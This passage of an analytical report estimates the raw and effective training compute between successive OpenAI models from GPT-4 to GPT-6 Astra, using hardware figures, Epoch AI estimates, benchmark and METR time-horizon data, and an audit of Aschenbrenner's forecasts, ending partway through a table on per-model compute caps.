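Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a third version on the day of the release. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him why the model wasn't called GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI can predict the gains from an order of magnitude more compute, together with efficiency improvements, and that this model matched what a 4.5 should be. If Chen meant that compute and efficiency together came to 10×, the effective step from GPT-4 was 10× and the raw compute step was smaller.

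The engineers who trained the model were clearer in a video excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. According to another remark in the video, OpenAI used "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". On a logarithmic scale, half of a 100× increment is 10×, which explains the name. The convention also suggests that the 10× refers to raw compute. The raw step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 70×, close to 100×, whereas the effective step was about 800×, half of which would be 28× on a logarithmic scale.

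The hardware gives an independent check. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024, it assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The chip count comes from a third-party estimate and from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation, this gives:

| | Chips | Days | Raw compute (FLOP) | Raw step from GPT-4 |
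|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 40,000 | 90 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6× |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 13× |
| Both high | 100,000 | 165 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 27× |

The two inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the range is about 7× to 23×. The chip count could be too low, because it describes one site and OpenAI says it used several clusters. But training across several clusters is less efficient, so utilisation may have been lower.

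An estimate based on the model's size points to the lower part of this range. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in an AI newsletter, reaches 10× by assuming 5 times as many parameters and twice as much data, and warns that no released numbers support this. But it also puts GPT-4 at about 200 billion active parameters and GPT-4.5 at about 600 billion, a 3× increase. With twice the data, the raw step would be 6×, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10× figure is therefore a fair summary of what OpenAI intended and what outsiders can infer, but nobody outside the company knows the step to better than a factor of about two.

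The trend from Ho and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 8× for the 25 months between August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and September 2024. Combined with a raw step of 10× to 13×, this gives an effective step of 80× to 100×. Launch prices suggest a much smaller step. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 2.5× the $30 it had charged for GPT-4. With a raw step of 13×, the price formula used for GPT-4 then implies a multiplier of only 2× and an effective step of about 25×. The formula is no more reliable here than it was for GPT-4, but it does show that OpenAI passed on some of the cost of a bigger model instead of offsetting it with better methods.

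### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute either. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thinks the total was probably below 10^26. The biggest unknown is how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 200% of the pre-training compute. At the median estimate, GPT-5 used about 2.4× the raw compute of GPT-4 and roughly a fifth of that of GPT-4.5.

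This fits what is known about the smaller models OpenAI was selling at the time. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.2 × 10^25. If OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 on a similar scale and added 10% to 200% for reinforcement learning, the total would be between 2.4 and 6.7 × 10^25.

Epoch AI attributes the choice mainly to the returns from post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it raises the total by only 2%.

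Epoch AI also estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by roughly 10× without losing performance. In its illustration, both models have $2 million of post-training, but one that costs $200 million to pre-train performs no better than one that costs $20 million to pre-train and uses the new post-training methods. Epoch AI warns that the 10× figure is rough, rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The dollar amounts are only illustrative. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute in the middle row of the table above would cost about $370 million.

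The estimates for the two models are at least consistent with this claim. If reasoning techniques replace a factor of 10 in pre-training compute, OpenAI needed about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training to match GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's training used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and reinforcement learning used 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training, then pre-training used between 1.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

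OpenAI's own launch figures for GPT-4.5 show how strong the case for reasoning was. The company compared the new model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
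| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, but a far smaller model with reasoning training easily beat GPT-4.5 on three of them. OpenAI probably also thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and would have seen that as a disaster, You told Transformer.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning requires well-designed tasks, which take time to make. The model must also attempt many of them, and each attempt is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much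 this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

People disagree about whether GPT-4.5 also showed that scaling up pre-training was bringing smaller gains. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was seeing the same returns from scale as before and that the model performed as expected from earlier ones. But one of the engineers in the video says that OpenAI was short of compute up to GPT-4 and, in some respects, short of data with GPT-4.5. Both accounts can be true. A 10× step should produce a smaller improvement than a 70× step, and many people compared GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, whose gains came from a different source.

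### How large the effective step to GPT-5 was

GPT-5's raw step was so small that the effective step depends almost entirely on the multiplier. The table starts from the raw step of 2.5× and adds different estimates of better methods. Unless stated otherwise, they cover the 29 months between the two releases:

| What the count includes | Multiplier | Step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute only | 1× | 2.5× |
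| Public recipes and data at small scale (Patel and Han) | 3× | 7× |
| Trend in next-token loss (Ho and colleagues) | 11× | 27× |
| The same trend over 33 months, between the ends of training | 15× | 38× |
| Trend in next-token loss, plus 10× for reasoning | 110× | 270× |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all methods, 10× a year | 260× | 650× |

The 33 months in the fourth row are based on the assumption that GPT-5 finished training about three months before its release. With algorithmic progress estimated only from the trend, GPT-5 had tens of times GPT-4's effective compute, far below the 500× rule. Adding reasoning gains brings the estimate close to 500× or above it.

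The row that adds 10× for reasoning counts reinforcement learning twice. The 10× is the increase in pre-training compute that would match the gain from reinforcement learning, so it should multiply pre-training compute alone, but the raw step of 2.5× already includes the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning. The corrected step is about 250× if reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pre-training, about 140× if it used the same amount, and about 90× if it used twice as much.

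Oddly, this correction makes the step smaller the more reinforcement learning OpenAI did. This happens because the 10× stays fixed, and it comes mostly from early reasoning models trained with little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, in an article written jointly with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimates that o1's extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A model that used ten or twenty times as much compute for this training as o1 should have gained more than 10×, though nobody has measured how much more.

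Epoch AI estimates that only about half of the reasoning gain in Anthropic's models came from training. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, the training share is about 3×, and the step in that row falls from 270× to about 85×.

The joint article shows that total FLOP badly understates the gains from reasoning training. Such training, combined with longer thinking, raised GPT-4o's score on the hardest GPQA questions from 48% to 77%, and on difficult mathematics from 50% to 95%. According to the article, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. DeepSeek had a similar result with R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which adds only 0.08 OOMs to raw compute.

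Some estimates are much higher than any in the table. The builders of one model for forecasting AI progress put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000×, or 4 OOMs. One of them argues that no affordable amount of extra thinking would let an older model catch up on hard tasks. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, while GPT-5 manages tasks of more than two hours. This is a good argument that GPT-5 can do new things, but compute equivalents mean little for such tasks.

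### What the benchmarks show

Epoch AI compared the gains in test scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both cases. If GPT-5 had been only 2.5 times GPT-4 in effective compute, its scores should have risen far less than GPT-4's did. Epoch AI couldn't use the same tests for both comparisons, because those on which GPT-3 could make some progress were nearly solved before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, for example, and o4-mini scored 99% on a coding test called HumanEval. Epoch AI therefore chose tests that were prominent in each period and that the older model did badly on.

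Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the comparison somewhat subjective. The comparison also measures gains in percentage points, which treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 90% to 95%. Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests and used scores from later versions instead, one of them from April 2024, so the gains up to GPT-5 are probably understated.

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it puts GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is 90% of the first.

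If the time horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute, and a step of 800× from GPT-3 to GPT-4 produced the first gain, then the second gain required an effective step of 800^0.9, or about 400×. The full range of 250× to 2,400× for GPT-4 gives 140× to 1,100×, which agrees with the table rows that include reasoning. This rough estimate rests on a shaky assumption, because the 800× leaves out GPT-4's post-training, which also helped it on METR's tasks, and nobody knows whether the power stayed the same when developers changed how they train.

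The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Yet Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than 3× GPT-4's training compute. The training compute of the largest models kept growing about 5× a year, but those models often weren't the best ones. A measure that tracked only the raw compute of leading models would have shown progress nearly stopping while benchmark scores and time horizons were improving faster.

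### Compute that the estimates leave out

Some of the apparent reduction in GPT-5's training compute may be compute that OpenAI used elsewhere. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so the sum of pre-training and post-training captured nearly all of it. Epoch AI and its co-authors describe three uses of compute that this sum can miss, and Epoch AI's own training compute estimates exclude such uses.

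Distillation could matter most. Usually, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of the much larger Behemoth. A full account would include the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and produce the teacher's outputs, but most rules and estimates cover only the student's training.

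OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 in this way. Interconnects argues that OpenAI finished it long before releasing it and used it internally to help train other models, probably including a later version of GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI has established that GPT-5 learned from it. If it did, including all of GPT-4.5's training compute would raise GPT-5's total from 5 × 10^25 to about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the raw step from GPT-4 from 2.5× to about 15×. But GPT-4.5 could have helped train many models. Adding its full compute to each model's total would count the same run several times, and there is no agreed way to divide it.

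Synthetic data raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and generating that text took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI and its co-authors call this an extreme case, yet leaving out the generation compute changes the total by only about 0.1 OOMs. Leaving out the compute used to train GPT-4o is again the larger omission. Smaller models can also supply data for larger ones, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.5 partly on such data. The EU counts the compute for generating synthetic data, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Neither approach clearly covers newer practices. Kimi K2's developer, for example, used other models to build whole training environments, including the tasks, tools and marking criteria.

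The third is reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training one can involve generating and grading millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but there is no public estimate of how much compute went into them.

Estimates of final-run compute exclude experiments. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was about five times smaller.

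### An audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts

GPT-5 also tests the most detailed public forecast of effective compute. In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner expected roughly another 100,000× over the four years after GPT-4, in addition to gains from unhobbling. At a steady pace, that is 1.25 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1,000× by GPT-5's release in August 2025.

In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, one analyst checked his forecasts against public data and concluded that they mostly held up. He tested forecast rates of about 0.5 OOMs a year each for raw compute, algorithms and unhobbling. For raw compute, he projected a trend line from GPT-4 at that rate and compared it with later models, using figures from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs above the line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and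 GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below, and Meta's Behemoth, which was still in training, was 0.76 below.

Two of these results depend on how compute is counted. Epoch AI's chip figures imply 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, slightly above the line's forecast of 1.9 × 10^26. For Behemoth, the analyst suggested that overheads such as communication between chips could raise the total by 2× to 6× and bring the model close to the line. But the audit's figure for GPT-4, where the line starts, includes no such adjustment, so adjusting only Behemoth would mix two definitions of compute.

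The estimate for algorithms has a bigger problem because it uses the wrong time span. The analyst credited better optimisers with 1.5×, mixture of experts with 2× and better data with 1.2×, for about 3.5× in total, or about 10× on the most optimistic published figures. The audit spreads these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4" and gets 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, but GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier. Over 27 months, the gains are only 0.25 to 0.46 OOMs a year, below the forecast. According to the leaks, GPT-4 was already a mixture of experts, so part of the 2× wasn't new. One reader also objected that developers of new optimisers often report big savings, but few of these optimisers end up in large training runs.

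The audit estimates unhobbling at 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs a year, using a method it describes as heuristic. It found that spending on data centres and total chip production were roughly in line with the forecast, but the largest single training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, rather than the 300,000 the forecast implied. The same shortage made a 10^27 FLOP run impractical for OpenAI, which had plenty of chips in total but could not spare enough for one run.

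Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is 0.8 OOMs below the forecast of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP for August 2025, a shortfall about as large as that of Behemoth, the lowest model in the audit. Adding algorithmic progress at its trend rate gives an effective-compute step of 27× to 38×, compared with the 1,000× that Aschenbrenner's overall forecast implies for that date. GPT-4.5 came closer to the forecast, at 80× to 100× compared with about 250× for its release date. Aschenbrenner had expected most of the growth to come from raw compute and pre-training methods, with unhobbling on top. In GPT-5, the gains from reasoning, which count as unhobbling in this scheme, were probably as large as all the trend-based gains in pre-training methods.

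## From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. It says it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, but does not give the training time or total FLOP. Plausible values for the missing numbers give 2 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 5 to 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. Including the usual rate of algorithmic improvement, the effective-compute step is about 13× to 40×. Tests of the length of tasks the models can complete suggest a larger step.

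### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI described Astra as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Asked whether Astra was a new pre-trained model and how large it was, he declined to discuss internal details and didn't answer the first question. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention the number of GPUs.

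Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". He must have meant individual GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) treats the figure as a count of server racks, but each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, far more than OpenAI had.

Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a short Chinese news item that credits another outlet, reports that OpenAI completed Astra's *pre-training* on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is more specific than what OpenAI said. The English-language statements refer only to "training", which could also include reinforcement learning.

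| Input | OpenAI or Nvidia | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | More than 100,000 | Same figure |
| Type of GPU | Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Same |
| Stage of training | "Training" | Pre-training (Caijing) |
| Length of the run | No figure | Pre-training from about January to July 2026, in an unofficial timeline |
| Parameters and tokens | No figure | Guesses |

### GPT-5.5 and the meaning of "trained"

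The same ambiguity had come up a little over four months earlier with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which runs Nvidia GB200 systems. Nvidia said that it and OpenAI had set up the first GB200 cluster of 100,000 GPUs together, and called GPT-5.5 "the product of that infrastructure running at full strength".

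SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* disputes the natural reading of this. It reports that OpenAI used the GB200 cluster only for reinforcement learning, and that the training never reached 100,000 GPUs. According to Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), which summarises the SemiAnalysis article, OpenAI pre-trained the underlying model on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, the H100 and H200. Brockman's later remark that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs fits this account, though it would also fit if GPT-5.5 had used exactly 100,000.

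Nobody has published a good estimate of GPT-5.5's compute. SemiAnalysis calls it OpenAI's first scale-up of pre-training since GPT-4.5, which suggests more pre-training than GPT-5 had but doesn't set an upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI pre-trained it with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as GPT-4.5 probably used, then ran reinforcement learning on 100,000 GB200 GPUs for 30 days at 15% utilisation, adding 1.0 × 10^26. The total would be 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 7 times GPT-5's. If that is roughly right, most of the increase in raw compute between GPT-5 and GPT-6 had already happened by April.

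The parameter counts quoted for GPT-5.5 are estimates from social media and forums. Some commenters infer its size from its price. GPT-5.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic charged a similar $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7, so these commenters put it in the same size class as GPT-5.5. Prices might help to rank models by size, but they can't give a parameter count.

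Even a reliable parameter count might not be enough to estimate training compute. *MAI-1*, a page of notes on Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, gives the details that OpenAI withholds about its own models. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on each token, and it trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 35 billion × 33.6 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 29 times too high and nearly as much as the low estimate for Astra.

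### A bounded calculation for Astra

With the number of GPUs known, the hardware method gives a range. A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. If OpenAI used exactly 100,000 of them at 35% utilisation for 30 days, the run took

100,000 GPUs × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 30 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

A 90-day training run would have taken 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14× Epoch AI's median estimate of 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 32× its estimate for GPT-4. At the low end of the range, about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the multiples are 4.5× and 11×.

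OpenAI has disclosed only a minimum number of GPUs, so the duration and utilisation are assumptions. The assumed utilisation of 35% is towards the low end of Epoch AI's typical range, which seems right for one of the first runs at a new scale.

Training duration matters more, and 30 to 90 days may be too short. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that training runs last two to nine months, which would give 4.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

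OpenAI's schedule gives a rough upper limit on Astra's training compute. In March 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at Abilene. This was probably GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning. By 1 August, OpenAI was reporting mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. If Astra's training could not start until GPT-5.5's finished in late March, it had about four months, enough for 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The unofficial timeline has pre-training lasting about six months, enough for 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That would require the two runs to overlap, which may well have happened, since OpenAI was still adding hardware at the site.

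If "largest-ever" refers to total compute, Astra must have used more than GPT-4.5's roughly 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That much compute would take 36 days on these assumptions, so the 30-day figure is probably a little low. But OpenAI may only have meant the number of GPUs.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been scaling up the new kind of post-training by perhaps 10× every four months, which added little to total training compute while post-training made up about 1% of it. At that rate, post-training would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it again would nearly double the total. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in total training compute to resume, though it noted that a shortage of good data or reinforcement-learning tasks could prevent this. It doesn't seem to have estimated Astra's compute since. None of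 the ten publications in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run from 4 November to 3 December 2026, is about it.

### How number format and post-training change the result

The calculation uses the GPU's 16-bit speed. Developers increasingly train in a less precise 8-bit format, in which Blackwell GPUs can do about twice as many operations per second. If OpenAI did so, the same GPUs could have performed up to twice as many FLOP in the same time, although waiting for memory and for other GPUs would probably reduce utilisation. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 also uses 16-bit speeds, and there are hints that OpenAI trained that model in 8-bit. If it used 8-bit for both models, both estimates would double and the ratio between them would stay the same.

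Post-training could raise or lower the estimate. If the 100,000 GPUs did only pre-training, the total should also include the compute for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimated at 10% to 200% of pre-training compute for GPT-5. If the GPUs spent most of their time on reinforcement learning, as SemiAnalysis reports for GPT-5.5, utilisation was lower, and OpenAI may have done the pre-training on other hardware.

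| Assumption | 30 days (FLOP) | 90 days (FLOP) | Raw step from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (16-bit, 35% utilisation) | 2.3 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 5–14× |
| 50% utilisation | 3.2 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 6–19× |
| 8-bit format, 35% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 9–27× |
| Base case plus 200% for reinforcement learning | 6.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 14–41× |
| Reinforcement learning only, 15% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2–6× |

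The last row leaves out pre-training, so it is a minimum for that case rather than an estimate of the total.

Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but didn't say whether this was part of the final run. According to Axios, Astra is the first OpenAI model whose training other models significantly helped to supervise. A count of the training GPUs wouldn't include the compute those models used unless they ran on the same cluster.

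If OpenAI had kept scaling raw compute 100× with each whole-number release, GPT-6 would have used about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, far more than the highest figure in the table. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs would need 76 years to do that much computation. Huang says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, which would cut the time to 19 years. The slower trend of 5× a year, starting from GPT-4, would have reached 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, 9 to 26 times the base case.

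### What other developers have used

Astra's run may not have been much larger than the run for xAI's Grok 3, which finished a year and a half earlier. In a 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and labeled the estimate "High-precision". OpenAI's 100,000 GPUs would need about 61 days to match that. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP.

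GPT-4.5 came out in the same month and probably passed 10^26 FLOP as well. The list gives it 6.4 × 10^25, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. An estimate based on the number of chips and the training time is about four times as high. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For one DeepSeek model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

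Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but marks the estimate as speculative. It based the estimate on the likely size of an earlier, smaller Claude model and considered 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP plausible.

The list predates Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, none of which has a reliable public compute figure. A footnote in OpenAI's launch post describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards, so the two presumably share the same large training run. Mythos launched at $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7, which suggests a much larger model. But price is no better a guide to compute here than it was for GPT-4.

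Benchmark scores can't replace the missing compute figures either. Epoch AI doesn't apply its benchmark method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute when answering, and nearly all leading models are now reasoning models. It also gave no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better algorithms would have made the estimate too high. Both problems are worse for 2026 models.

What outsiders can estimate is how much hardware each company had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts each developer's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. A Grace Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit, so Astra's 100,000 GPUs were worth about 250,000 H100s:

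| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share that a run on Astra's GPUs would use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 25% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 41% |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore have trained models on Astra's scale without giving up most of their other work. Both have probably expanded their compute since. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

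The same data show that only a small part of OpenAI's compute growth went into its flagship training runs. Its total compute grew about 17× between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research. An Astra-sized run would have taken roughly 29% of the research half, making it far more feasible than the 10^27 FLOP run that had been out of reach a year earlier.

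### Checking the step against capabilities

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress give a wide range for the effective-compute step from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The 13-month gap used here is the time between their releases, because OpenAI hasn't said when either model finished training.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier over 13 months | Effective step |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (public recipes and data) | 1.6× | 7–22× |
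| Ho and colleagues (trend in next-token loss) | 2.9× | 13–40× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 10× a year, including post-training | 12× | 55–165× |

If effective compute followed Ho and colleagues' trend, GPT-6 had 350 to 1,000 times as much as GPT-4. That is about the same increase as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI numbered GPT-6 two generations after GPT-4.

METR's time horizons provide a check that doesn't depend on compute estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about 12× over 13 months. GPT-5 could handle tasks of a little over two hours, and METR now finds horizons of up to 27 hours, which is consistent with that growth, although METR has since moved to harder tasks. The 12× comes from a trend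 across many companies' models, not a direct comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-6.

| Step | Raw compute | Time horizon | Horizon doublings per doubling of raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70× | 36× | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.5× | 25× | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 5–14× | about 12× (trend) | 1.0–1.7 |

Capability outpaced raw compute most between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and outpaced it by less after that because OpenAI went back to larger runs. Over the two steps, the time horizon grew about 300×. If time horizon had scaled with raw compute as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, this growth would have taken about 900 times GPT-4's raw compute, but Astra probably used only 11 to 32 times as much.

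On the same shaky assumption as for GPT-5, a 12× gain in time horizon corresponds to an effective step of about 100×. Using the full range for GPT-4's step gives 50× to 230×. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 10× a year and is well above the pre-training trend, so a good part of Astra's gain probably came from post-training. Developers may also have become better at training models on the kinds of tasks METR uses, in which case the result is weaker evidence about other abilities.

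Another test suggests that Astra's underlying model improved a lot too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out any reasoning, so long written reasoning can't explain the result. The estimated time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, which roughly matches a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. In an earlier forecast based on models up to April 2026, the same researchers expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The result is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks. Either a larger pre-training run or a change in architecture would explain the jump, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it changed the architecture.

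Astra's gains on ordinary benchmarks vary widely. OpenAI's own figures compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Estimating effective compute from the index would therefore show almost no step, while the step on ARC-AGI-3 would be too large to measure because Astra scored close to the maximum.

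## What cap sizes the past steps suggest

On central estimates, effective compute rose about 100× from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 800× from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 100× from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 50× from GPT-5 to GPT-6. A 10× cap on each new model would have ruled out making any of these steps in a single jump. But OpenAI also released models in between, and the steps between consecutive releases were much smaller. How strict a cap is therefore depends on which earlier model is the baseline, as well as on the cap's size.

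### The steps side by side

| Step | Raw step | Effective, low | Effective, central | Effective, high | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 75× | 75× | 100× | 300× | How many times GPT-2 trained on the same text |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70× | 250× | 800× | 2,400× | The leaked compute figure and OpenAI's unpublished methods |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10–13× | 25× | 50× | 100× | Whether OpenAI's methods kept up with the field's trend |
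| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.5× | 7× | 100× | 650× | How much reasoning training was worth |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 5–14× | 7× | 50× | 165× | Gains from post-training, and the length of the run |

The central figures for GPT-5 and GPT-6 are midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, between estimates from two methods. For GPT-5, the trend in pre-training methods gives about 30× and METR's time horizons suggest about 400×. For GPT-6, the same methods give about 23× and 100×.

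The high figure for GPT-3 exceeds the 150× implied by a raw step of 75× because the raw step can also vary here, and the gain from fresh text shrinks as the raw step grows.

To see which input matters most, we can vary one across its range and hold the other fixed. The spread is the top of a range divided by the bottom:

| Step | Raw compute | Spread | Better methods | Spread |
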